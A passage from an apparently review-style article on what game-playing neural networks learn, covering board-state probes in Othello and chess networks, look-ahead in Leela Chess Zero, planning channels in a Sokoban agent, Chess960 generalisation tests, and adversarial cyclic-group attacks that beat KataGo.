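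Some human concepts hardly appeared, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop. Most of the missing concepts concern pawns, but the probes may have failed to detect them, because a probe that could use only a few activations at a time might miss facts spread over many squares.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe of AlphaZero's network was furthest off in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a pending capture because its search plays out the exchange first, whereas AlphaZero's network must account for it.

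These probes all test for ideas that humans already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for ideas that humans lack. They looked for vectors in its activations that accounted for the plans it chose with search, favouring those with few non-zero entries. They kept a vector only if another network could learn the concept from examples and use it, and if the vector contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They used these vectors to make chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters.

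In one puzzle, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the side of the board away from its attack, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most players would capture on the side where they were attacking. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions, all four grandmasters chose its moves more often than before. There were only four players, and practice may explain part of the gain. Schut and colleagues report that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. AlphaZero's knowledge therefore extends beyond human chess theory, but it is still knowledge about chess.

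### The case for local rules

The blog post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the network holds many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write Othello's flipping rule once and apply it to every tile in every direction. For example, one neuron in the network's early layers responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it marks nearby tiles in that row as the opponent's.

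*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measures how common such neurons are. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron responds, using at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well, with an r² above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, but accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

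The researchers also switched off only the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern was what made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. For tiles away from the centre, the probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the move legal. The rules these neurons follow therefore affect the network's moves, but the network usually had other ways to reach the same prediction. Just over half the neurons in the layer did not fit a short rule.

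The network may still represent the board. According to Singh and colleagues, the early layers build a representation of the board, and layers 5 and 6 apply rules to it to find legal moves. A commenter on the blog post points out that a network may need to repeat even a general rule for every tile, so storing many local rules could be close to the best this architecture can do. The more important question is whether the rules together form a consistent model of the game.

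### Tests of consistency

Checking whether each predicted move is legal is a weak test of consistency. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using the state of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

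They propose two better tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards and a continuation is legal on only one of them, the network should allow it only after the sequence that leads to that board. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. In a further test, the network plays a game while the researchers replace some of its moves with random legal ones, which they call detours.

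| Othello-GPT trained on | Same board, same continuations | Different boards told apart (recall) | Fully legal games, no detours | Fully legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

The synthetic-game network comes close to a perfect model of Othello's rules. The championship network fails, but the test for identical boards is harsh on a network that predicts human moves, because legal but bad moves may fall below the 1 per cent probability threshold. The order of moves may also reveal how strong the players are, as Karvonen's chess networks suggest, so the best prediction can differ even when the board is the same. The detour test, which replaces some of the moves in a game, avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves. Replacing 1 per cent of moves cut the share of the championship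 network's games that were fully legal to 66 per cent. At that rate about 45 per cent of 60-move games should contain a replaced move, so most of the games with a detour included an illegal move.

The same paper shows that a good probe result can be misleading. A network trained on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan almost always predicted legal turns, and a probe could read the current intersection from it 91 per cent of the time. But the network scored 0.10 on the test of whether it allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place.

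In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a network generalises when it learns something new from little data. They randomly labelled every Othello board 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and examined its predictions for other games, then repeated this many times with new labels. If the network generalises based on the board, it should always predict the same label for two games that reach the same board, and often predict different labels for games that reach different boards.

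A transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, gained no advantage from earlier training on Othello. It scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, while a network that had never seen the game scored 0.708 and 0.843. The Othello-trained transformer tended to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks of another design to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still implied the correct legal moves. The networks had recovered only as much of the board as their original task needed.

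A transformer predicted the paths of simulated planets almost perfectly, but after further training to predict the forces on them, its force predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

These results are compatible with the interventions. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to predict legal moves, and the later experiments show that further training on a new task does not automatically build on that board. Even a probe that reads each tile correctly 99.5 per cent of the time would get all 64 tiles right in only about 73 per cent of positions, assuming its errors are independent.

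Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks often have internal models that capture real regularities, but that their competence comes from many locally reliable fragments rather than a few general principles. His account of this "fractured understanding" fits this evidence well. On this view, a network can have a real model of one game and still apply little of it to a slightly different task.

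### What size and data change

Later layers represent the board more accurately. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes read the board from an eight-layer Othello network with 90.8 per cent accuracy after the first layer and 99.5 per cent from the sixth onwards. Probes could also read the board from a single-layer network, so a network doesn't need to be large to represent the board in some form.

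Larger networks use some of their extra layers to work out the board, rather than leaving them all for choosing a move. Karvonen's 8-layer chess network represented the board most accurately at layer 6, while the 16-layer one reached similar accuracy only at layer 12. The 16-layer network's final board was slightly better, with 99.6 per cent of squares correct compared with 99.1 per cent for the 8-layer network.

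The Othello network trained on synthetic games seems to owe its low error mostly to the amount of data rather than to the randomness of the games, since the synthetic data set was more than a hundred times larger than the human one. Yuan and Søgaard compared the two kinds of game using 20,000 of each. Without earlier language training, all seven models made fewer illegal predictions after training on human games. GPT-2's error, for example, was 17.7 per cent with human games and 26.8 per cent with synthetic ones. However, each model was tested on the kind of game it had trained on, and human games are more predictable. Karvonen's success with 16 million human games also suggests that the amount of data matters more than whether the games are random.

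Variety probably matters more for detours, because expert games leave out most of the bad but legal moves that a detour introduces, while random games include them. Nobody has shown whether a network trained on 20 million expert games would handle detours.

Networks that imitate humans can also learn to rely on the wrong cues. Video game players often hold down a key for many frames in a row, so a network could predict most key presses by repeating the last one, whatever is on the screen. A more causal policy would respond to the things that made the player act. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, used more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play to study whether policies become more causal with scale. In a simple test problem, more data and deeper networks produced more causal policies for some types of causal reasoning. Game-playing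 networks of up to 1.2 billion parameters showed a similar trend as size, depth and training time increased. A plausible reason is that shortcuts such as repeating the last key fail when the player changes action, so a network that has already learned them can reduce its loss further only by learning what prompts those changes.

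## Whether the network learns to look ahead

Planning in chess requires working out positions that have not yet arisen, as well as representing the current board. AlphaZero does this with a search program outside its network. The network itself processes only one position at a time, so the fact that the whole program looks ahead is not evidence that the network does. To test the network, researchers switch off the search and examine the network's internal computation as it chooses a move from a given position.

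A network's good moves don't show that it looks ahead. In a knight fork, a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to favour forks from their shape on the board, without computing that the knight will capture one of the pieces next turn. Better evidence would be that the network represents a specific later move and that this representation affects the move it chooses now, especially if the network also computes what the later move leads to. Search is more demanding, because the network would have to form several lines of play, evaluate them and choose the best.

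### Later moves in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. Without search, the network is rated above 2600 on Lichess. It stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads pass information between squares.

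"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on positions chosen to be hard to play by pattern alone. The starting set was 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. Removing those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and those that the full network got wrong left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 on the third move, counting both players' turns.

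For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by removing one piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected the full network's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. Then they ran the full network on the original position while replacing its activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If the correct move became much less likely, the network must have needed the information at that square.

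The third move's destination was unusually important. Swapping its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a fall of 1.88 would take a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Swapping the activations of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

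One attention head, labelled L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. Other heads each follow the moves of one kind of piece, such as rooks or knights. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from passing on what the piece could do after the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute some consequences of the third move as well as its destination.

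A probe identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights. That figure applies only to difficult puzzles that the network solves, so it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

A blog post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, calls the term "look-ahead" fuzzy and disputes that these results are evidence of an algorithm or a form of reasoning. One alternative explanation is that the network recognises whole patterns. Knight sacrifices that open a file for a rook are common in chess, and a network that had learned the pattern might mark g6 and h4 together. A probe could then read the third move, and damage to h4 would affect the first move, even though the network had never worked out one move from the other. The experiment with piece-specific heads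 counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but a large enough set of patterns could also include the consequences of moves.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. Swapping activations at the fifth move's destination square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe identified the seventh move's destination better than it did in a random network, but its accuracy was low, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

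The results depend heavily on the type of position. The fifth move matters a great deal when the opponent has just captured the piece that made the third move, but hardly at all when the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The head L12H12 responds mostly to lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active in lines that don't. The puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected were also unusual. In 83 per cent of them, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent before the selection.

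However, L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of captures whether it comes at moves one to three or moves three to five. That is hard to explain if the network has only memorised solutions to particular puzzles. The network seems instead to have learned tactical routines that it can reuse further along a line, though not a general procedure that works equally well in every position.

To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Swapping activations at the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network therefore represents later moves from both lines, and both affect its choice. This goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues tested, but it does not show that the network evaluates each line and compares the results. Cruz also says the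 experiments cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

### A checkmate found and discarded

A network can look ahead successfully without the result determining its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out a move after each layer of the same Leela network by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the activations to the output stage. Moves read out after layer 11 correspond to a rating of only 1117, compared with 2268 for the full network, so more than half of the rating gain comes in the last three layers.

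In the following position, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probability of that move and two others at different depths.

| Read out after | Queen takes f1, forcing mate | Queen takes h2 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
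| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move's early lead is weak evidence of look-ahead, because the first layers favour queen captures in general. At layer 12, which contains L12H12, the probability of the losing capture on h2 falls almost to zero and that of the winning capture rises to 88 per cent. The last two layers then reverse this, and the network retreats its queen. Yet when Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after each legal move, its value estimate was a 99.8 per cent chance of winning after the winning capture and a near-certain loss after any other move. Cutting the L12H12 link reduced the winning capture's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so look-ahead was still contributing to the output.

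They found 8,648 puzzles like this one, which they call forgotten, and 23,601 solved puzzles selected by the same rules. Swapping activations gave similar patterns in both groups, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90 per cent in solved ones. In 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the final layer's attention heads and lost that rank only in the last processing step.

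The likely cause is a learned preference for safe play. Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Its late layers also increasingly favour moves that protect its own king or reduce the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues edited layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. However, the edit doesn't test the override precisely, because the edited network also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general collection that no layer had solved before. The edit may work partly by making the network more aggressive, which tends to help in puzzles.

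In forgotten puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training data would put 93 per cent of its visits on the correct move, so the training target is not the cause of the network's mistakes. Such positions are probably too rare in training to outweigh a preference that is usually right. The full engine also finds the move if it has enough time to search.

The network can find the checkmate in this position by looking ahead, but it retreats its queen instead. A researcher who knew only about the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted checkmate, and one who saw only the retreat might have wrongly concluded that the network could not find the mate. To predict behaviour from a mechanism, researchers also need to know what else contributes to the output and which contribution prevails.

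### Plans in Sokoban

Leela's network learned from the results of search, so its look-ahead could be a compressed copy of the search procedure that programmers wrote. Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban are a cleaner test because they train without search and are given no simulator to plan with. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

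In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network of 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent received +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. The network uses a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network keeps a memory for each square of the grid, and its three layers run three times before every action.

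In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count such an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. When drawn on the grid as arrows, the predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. Editing the internal representations that the probes read could steer the agent onto a different plan.

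Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. They then edited the activations to reverse or turn a planned push, and the agent followed the edit 49 per cent of the time on average. It often failed to follow when the new direction would have trapped a box. The rate rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted an edit as successful if the agent followed at least one new direction that did not obviously trap a box. A probe for the agent's own movements also predicted well, but editing those activations changed its action only 7 per cent of the time. The agent's plan seems to consist mainly of the boxes' future movements.

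Extra computation improves the plan. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level, while its network keeps running, raises its success rate by 4.7 per cent. In levels that it solves only with this extra time, it would otherwise push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the rest of the solution. The benefit drops slightly after 16 steps of waiting.

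The agent also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. A two-step loop loses 0.2 points and finishing earns 10, so looping is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 2 percentage points. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves about 60 per cent faster during loops than at comparable times. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start of a level eliminated about three-quarters of the early loops. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, the agents replaced many of their loops with waiting.

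### How a path grows and stops

These experiments show that the agent has a plan, but not how the network builds it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this from the network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square. Many channels represent a direction. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from there.

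Small blocks of weights, called kernels, update each square from its neighbours. In a simplified example, a box is in column 2 of an empty row and the target is in column 6.

1. The network detects the box and the target. It activates the "right" channel at column 2, where the first push would start, and at column 5, where the last push would start.
2. One kernel extends the path forwards from the box to column 3. Another extends it backwards from the target to column 4. The two parts now meet.
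3. The kernels would carry the path past its ends, but signals from the box and the target add negative numbers there and stop it.
4. If there is a wall in column 4, it produces a negative number in the "right" channel. The same kernels carry this number back towards the box and erase the steps that led to the wall.
5. Another direction, such as "down", can now become active at the box. Kernels for turning are weaker than those for going straight, so the path tends to turn only when it cannot continue.

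If two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Separate channels store moves for later, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this information from the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. They also found similar channels and kernels in four other networks they trained independently.

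The kernels encode where a box will be after a push, so they are part of a learned predictor, the stricter kind of world model. The agent learned this on its own because it helped to earn reward.

Bush and colleagues compare the procedure to a search that works from both ends at once, and the weights support that comparison. It is less clear whether the procedure counts as search in the full sense. In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each competing plan was and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The network does revise plans and settle conflicts between them, but it may do so through the strength of activations rather than by estimating each plan's reward.

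### From small puzzles to large ones

A procedure that extends paths one square at a time should also work on a bigger grid. The original agent could not run on one, because its output stage accepts only 10 × 10 levels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes that read the planned action at each square, and combined these readings into one move. They left the weights of the planning layers unchanged.

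The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels (13 per cent) that were larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions, compared with 45 per cent of the levels in the same collection that fitted within the original size. The largest puzzles it solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as its training levels. On simple but long zig-zag levels, it succeeded on every grid up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however much computing time it had. The planning procedure thus works on larger puzzles under the same rules, but only up to a limit.

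The mechanism may explain the limit, since activations have to stay strong along the whole path. In the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. This supports their account of the mechanism, but it is only one level, and the agent solved it only after the researchers adjusted its weights.

### Do greater skill and scale deepen planning?

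If stronger play comes from longer plans, it might use more of a network's later layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested whether stronger play uses more of these layers in Maia-3, a 23-million-parameter network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input and predicts how someone at that level would move, so changing the rating changes the skill of its play without changing any weights.

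Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. If m_ℓ is the total change from the heads in layer ℓ, the average depth of the computation is

D = Σ ℓ m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

For example, if the heads in layer 2 account for a total change of 3 and those in layer 6 for a change of 1, D is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3.

D increased with every 100-point step in the input rating. From 700 to 2500, it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Almost two-thirds of the increase for knight forks came before a rating of 1200, so the increase mostly reflects a difference between beginners and moderately skilled players. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads that seem to respond to the geometry of knight moves contributed four to eight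 times more at the top rating.

Using deeper layers at higher skill settings does not necessarily mean planning further ahead, although Litman notes that human players do plan further ahead as they gain expertise. Average depth also increased for quiet moves and even for blunders. If the shift reflected look-ahead, it should be greatest in puzzles with long solutions. But compared with the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, which are too close to distinguish. The later heads may instead recognise tactics more precisely. Because the weights never change, the result concerns how one network uses its layers at different skill settings, not what a larger network learns.

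The evidence on scale is indirect. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that a larger Leela network solved and a smaller one did not, but they tested only the larger network for look-ahead. Their results therefore do not show that the extra size provided it. The smaller network might look less far ahead, or it might find the right line and then discard it. Sandmann and colleagues saw solutions appear and disappear in Leela networks of three widths, with 10 or 15 layers, so at least within that range, larger networks still lose solutions they have found.

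Taufeeque and colleagues report similar findings in Sokoban for a much smaller DRC network with one layer that runs once per step, so representing a plan does not require a large network. Most of the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After 200 million, the benefit stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had become better at choosing when to pause.

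These studies show that networks can learn to look ahead, but they do not measure how increasing a network's size alone affects how far ahead it looks. That would require training networks of different sizes on the same data and testing them on the same positions, including ones that the smaller networks get wrong. Researchers would also have to measure the number of lines a network considers separately from how many moves ahead it follows each one, because a larger network might consider more lines without following any of them further.

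## How the programs fare in unfamiliar positions and under changed rules

The Sokoban agent could solve somewhat larger puzzles than those it trained on, as long as the rules stayed the same. Chess960, also called Fischer Random chess, is a slightly bigger change from training because the back-rank pieces start in one of 960 arrangements. This makes memorised openings useless, but general principles should still hold. Three studies have used Chess960 to test chess networks that play without search, and their results seem at first to conflict.

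### Shuffled starting positions

Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, on Lichess. Playing mostly against other programs, it had a blitz rating of 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. A 515-point gap would normally give the higher-rated player an expected score of about 95 per cent, but Lichess rates the two games separately. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the change to Chess960 was too large for their models.

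Two papers from October 2025 reach different conclusions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that play in Chess960 shows that models rely on memorised patterns rather than understanding. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that chess transformers reliably made legal moves, adapted their strategy somewhat, and earned almost equal Lichess ratings in standard chess and Chess960.

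The sharp fall that Lomasov and colleagues report is in the accuracy of probes, not in results from games. They trained probes on the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues to recognise six strategic concepts in standard positions, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by strong players. The most accurate kind of probe lost between 4 and 11 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the concept. But the positions were new to the probes as well as to the network, so the probes may account for part of the fall. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions often did no better, but they had just 40 examples of each concept to learn from. Lomasov and colleagues also write that the network's play collapses in Chess960, but they cite Ruoss and colleagues, who had tested only the 9-million-parameter network.

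Mészáros and colleagues trained their own 270-million-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish.

| Test | Network | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess blitz rating, mostly against programs (Ruoss and colleagues) | 9 million parameters | 2054 | 1539 |
| Probe accuracy for well-placed knights (Lomasov and colleagues) | 270 million | 83.6% | 72.4% |
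| Score against weakened Stockfish (Mészáros and colleagues) | 270 million | 61% | 36% |
| Lichess rating, against people and programs (Mészáros and colleagues) | 270 million | 1550 | 1571 |

The Lichess ratings in the last row suggest that the network lost nothing in Chess960, but people played 57 per cent of its Chess960 games and only 14 per cent of its standard games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and so get worse at Chess960 too, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. That is plausible, but the ratings also look unreliable. The network receives only the current board as input, so it cannot detect that a position is repeating. This probably helps explain why it drew 41 per cent of its standard games and may have lowered its standard rating. Its Chess960 opponents had an average rating of 2041. A player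 with the network's rating of 1571 should score about 6 per cent against opponents of that strength, but the network scored 30 per cent. Either its opponents varied widely in strength or its rating had not settled after 100 games.

The tournament is better evidence because the network faced the same programs in both games. It dropped from third place to fifth out of six. The two networks also had similar Chess960 ratings on Lichess, 1539 and 1571. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from standard chess, where the smaller network was much stronger, so its rating dropped more between the two games.

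The network seems to choose its opening moves partly out of habit. In the 959 non-standard starting positions, it moved the pawn on c2 or d2 two squares forward 695 times. Stockfish did so 267 times and spread its choices much more evenly.

### Impossible boards and a new objective

Mészáros and colleagues also tested how far the network's knowledge of the rules extends. The network can choose any of 1,968 conceivable moves, including illegal ones. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. These positions made up 0.43 per cent of the data.

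On boards of this kind, at least 97 per cent of the network's moves were legal. In puzzles with a single good move, it chose Stockfish's top move 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent in ordinary puzzles. In positions taken from games, agreement with Stockfish fell from 56.3 to about 30 per cent. The strangest boards gave White two to four rooks and up to 15 knights against a lone king. There, 90.2 per cent of the network's moves were still legal but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's top move, so its grasp of the rules extended much further than its judgement of good moves.

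These are averages over sampled positions, and a hostile opponent could look for positions where the programs do worse. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker plays whichever legal move makes an illegal reply most likely.

Horde changes the objective as well as the pieces. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of them, but the network's input does not state the objective. The network's moves were legal 96 per cent of the time, but it finished last in the Horde tournament, winning 76 of its 500 games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. Mészáros and colleagues note that it did better as Black, with the new objective, than as White, with the usual one. This is weak evidence that it adapted its aim, because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too and Black has a slight advantage in Horde anyway.

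### A ring of stones

Chess960 and Horde are designed to be unfamiliar, but a program can also fail under the rules it trained on. The best-known case comes from Go, in which players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

```
.  B  B  B  B  .
B  W  W  W  W  B
B  W  B  B  W  B
B  W  B  +  W  B
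B  W  W  W  W  B
.  B  B  B  B  .
```

In this small position, 12 white stones form a closed ring, called a cyclic group. Three black stones are inside it and more surround it. Black captures all 12 white stones by playing at the plus sign, the only empty point next to the ring. In a real game the ring is larger and takes many moves to surround, so White has time to capture the stones inside or break out. Amateurs can easily learn to see the danger, but KataGo usually does not detect it until too late.

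In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found this weakness by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and trained only on its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo, then faced versions with stronger networks and more search as it improved.

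The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a simple added rule against early passing. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against that version, and it learned to exploit cyclic groups. The new attacker also beat the version without the rule.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
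|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo already plays much better than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo's network.

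The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this loop because they place all players on a single scale.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Players have since used the same method to beat several other leading Go programs.

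In the attacker's games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one position and had a gap in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, and then a few channels in layer 26 diverged sharply. Retraining on cyclic positions changed the same channels, which suggests that they are involved in the mistake.

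### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a later network that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the retrained networks, the attacker won 47 per cent of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of ring.

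Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly and beat all of them.

The first was KataGo's own continued retraining, which now included more cyclic positions. According to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, a new attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 positions per move, and 27 per cent at 65,536. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training data. Another attacker, which built larger, oblong rings, then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move.

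For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against KataGo. The final version of KataGo reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds if it had enough search. But the last attacker, using another variation on the ring, still won 42 per cent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. To a person, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defences did not carry over smoothly from one to the next.

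The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but it lost 78 per cent of games to an attacker adapted to it when it searched 65,536 positions per move. The original attacker, which had never trained against the program, also won 2.5 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness, and self-play training is a more likely one.

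KataGo is also vulnerable to an unrelated strategy called the gift attack. It gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position, makes that recapture illegal, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network when the network searched 512 positions per move.

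The network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, so the failure is not due to missing information. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, says the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The rule affects fewer than one position in a thousand, and the same shape is usually harmless in real games. The network seems to have learned that it can almost always ignore the rule.

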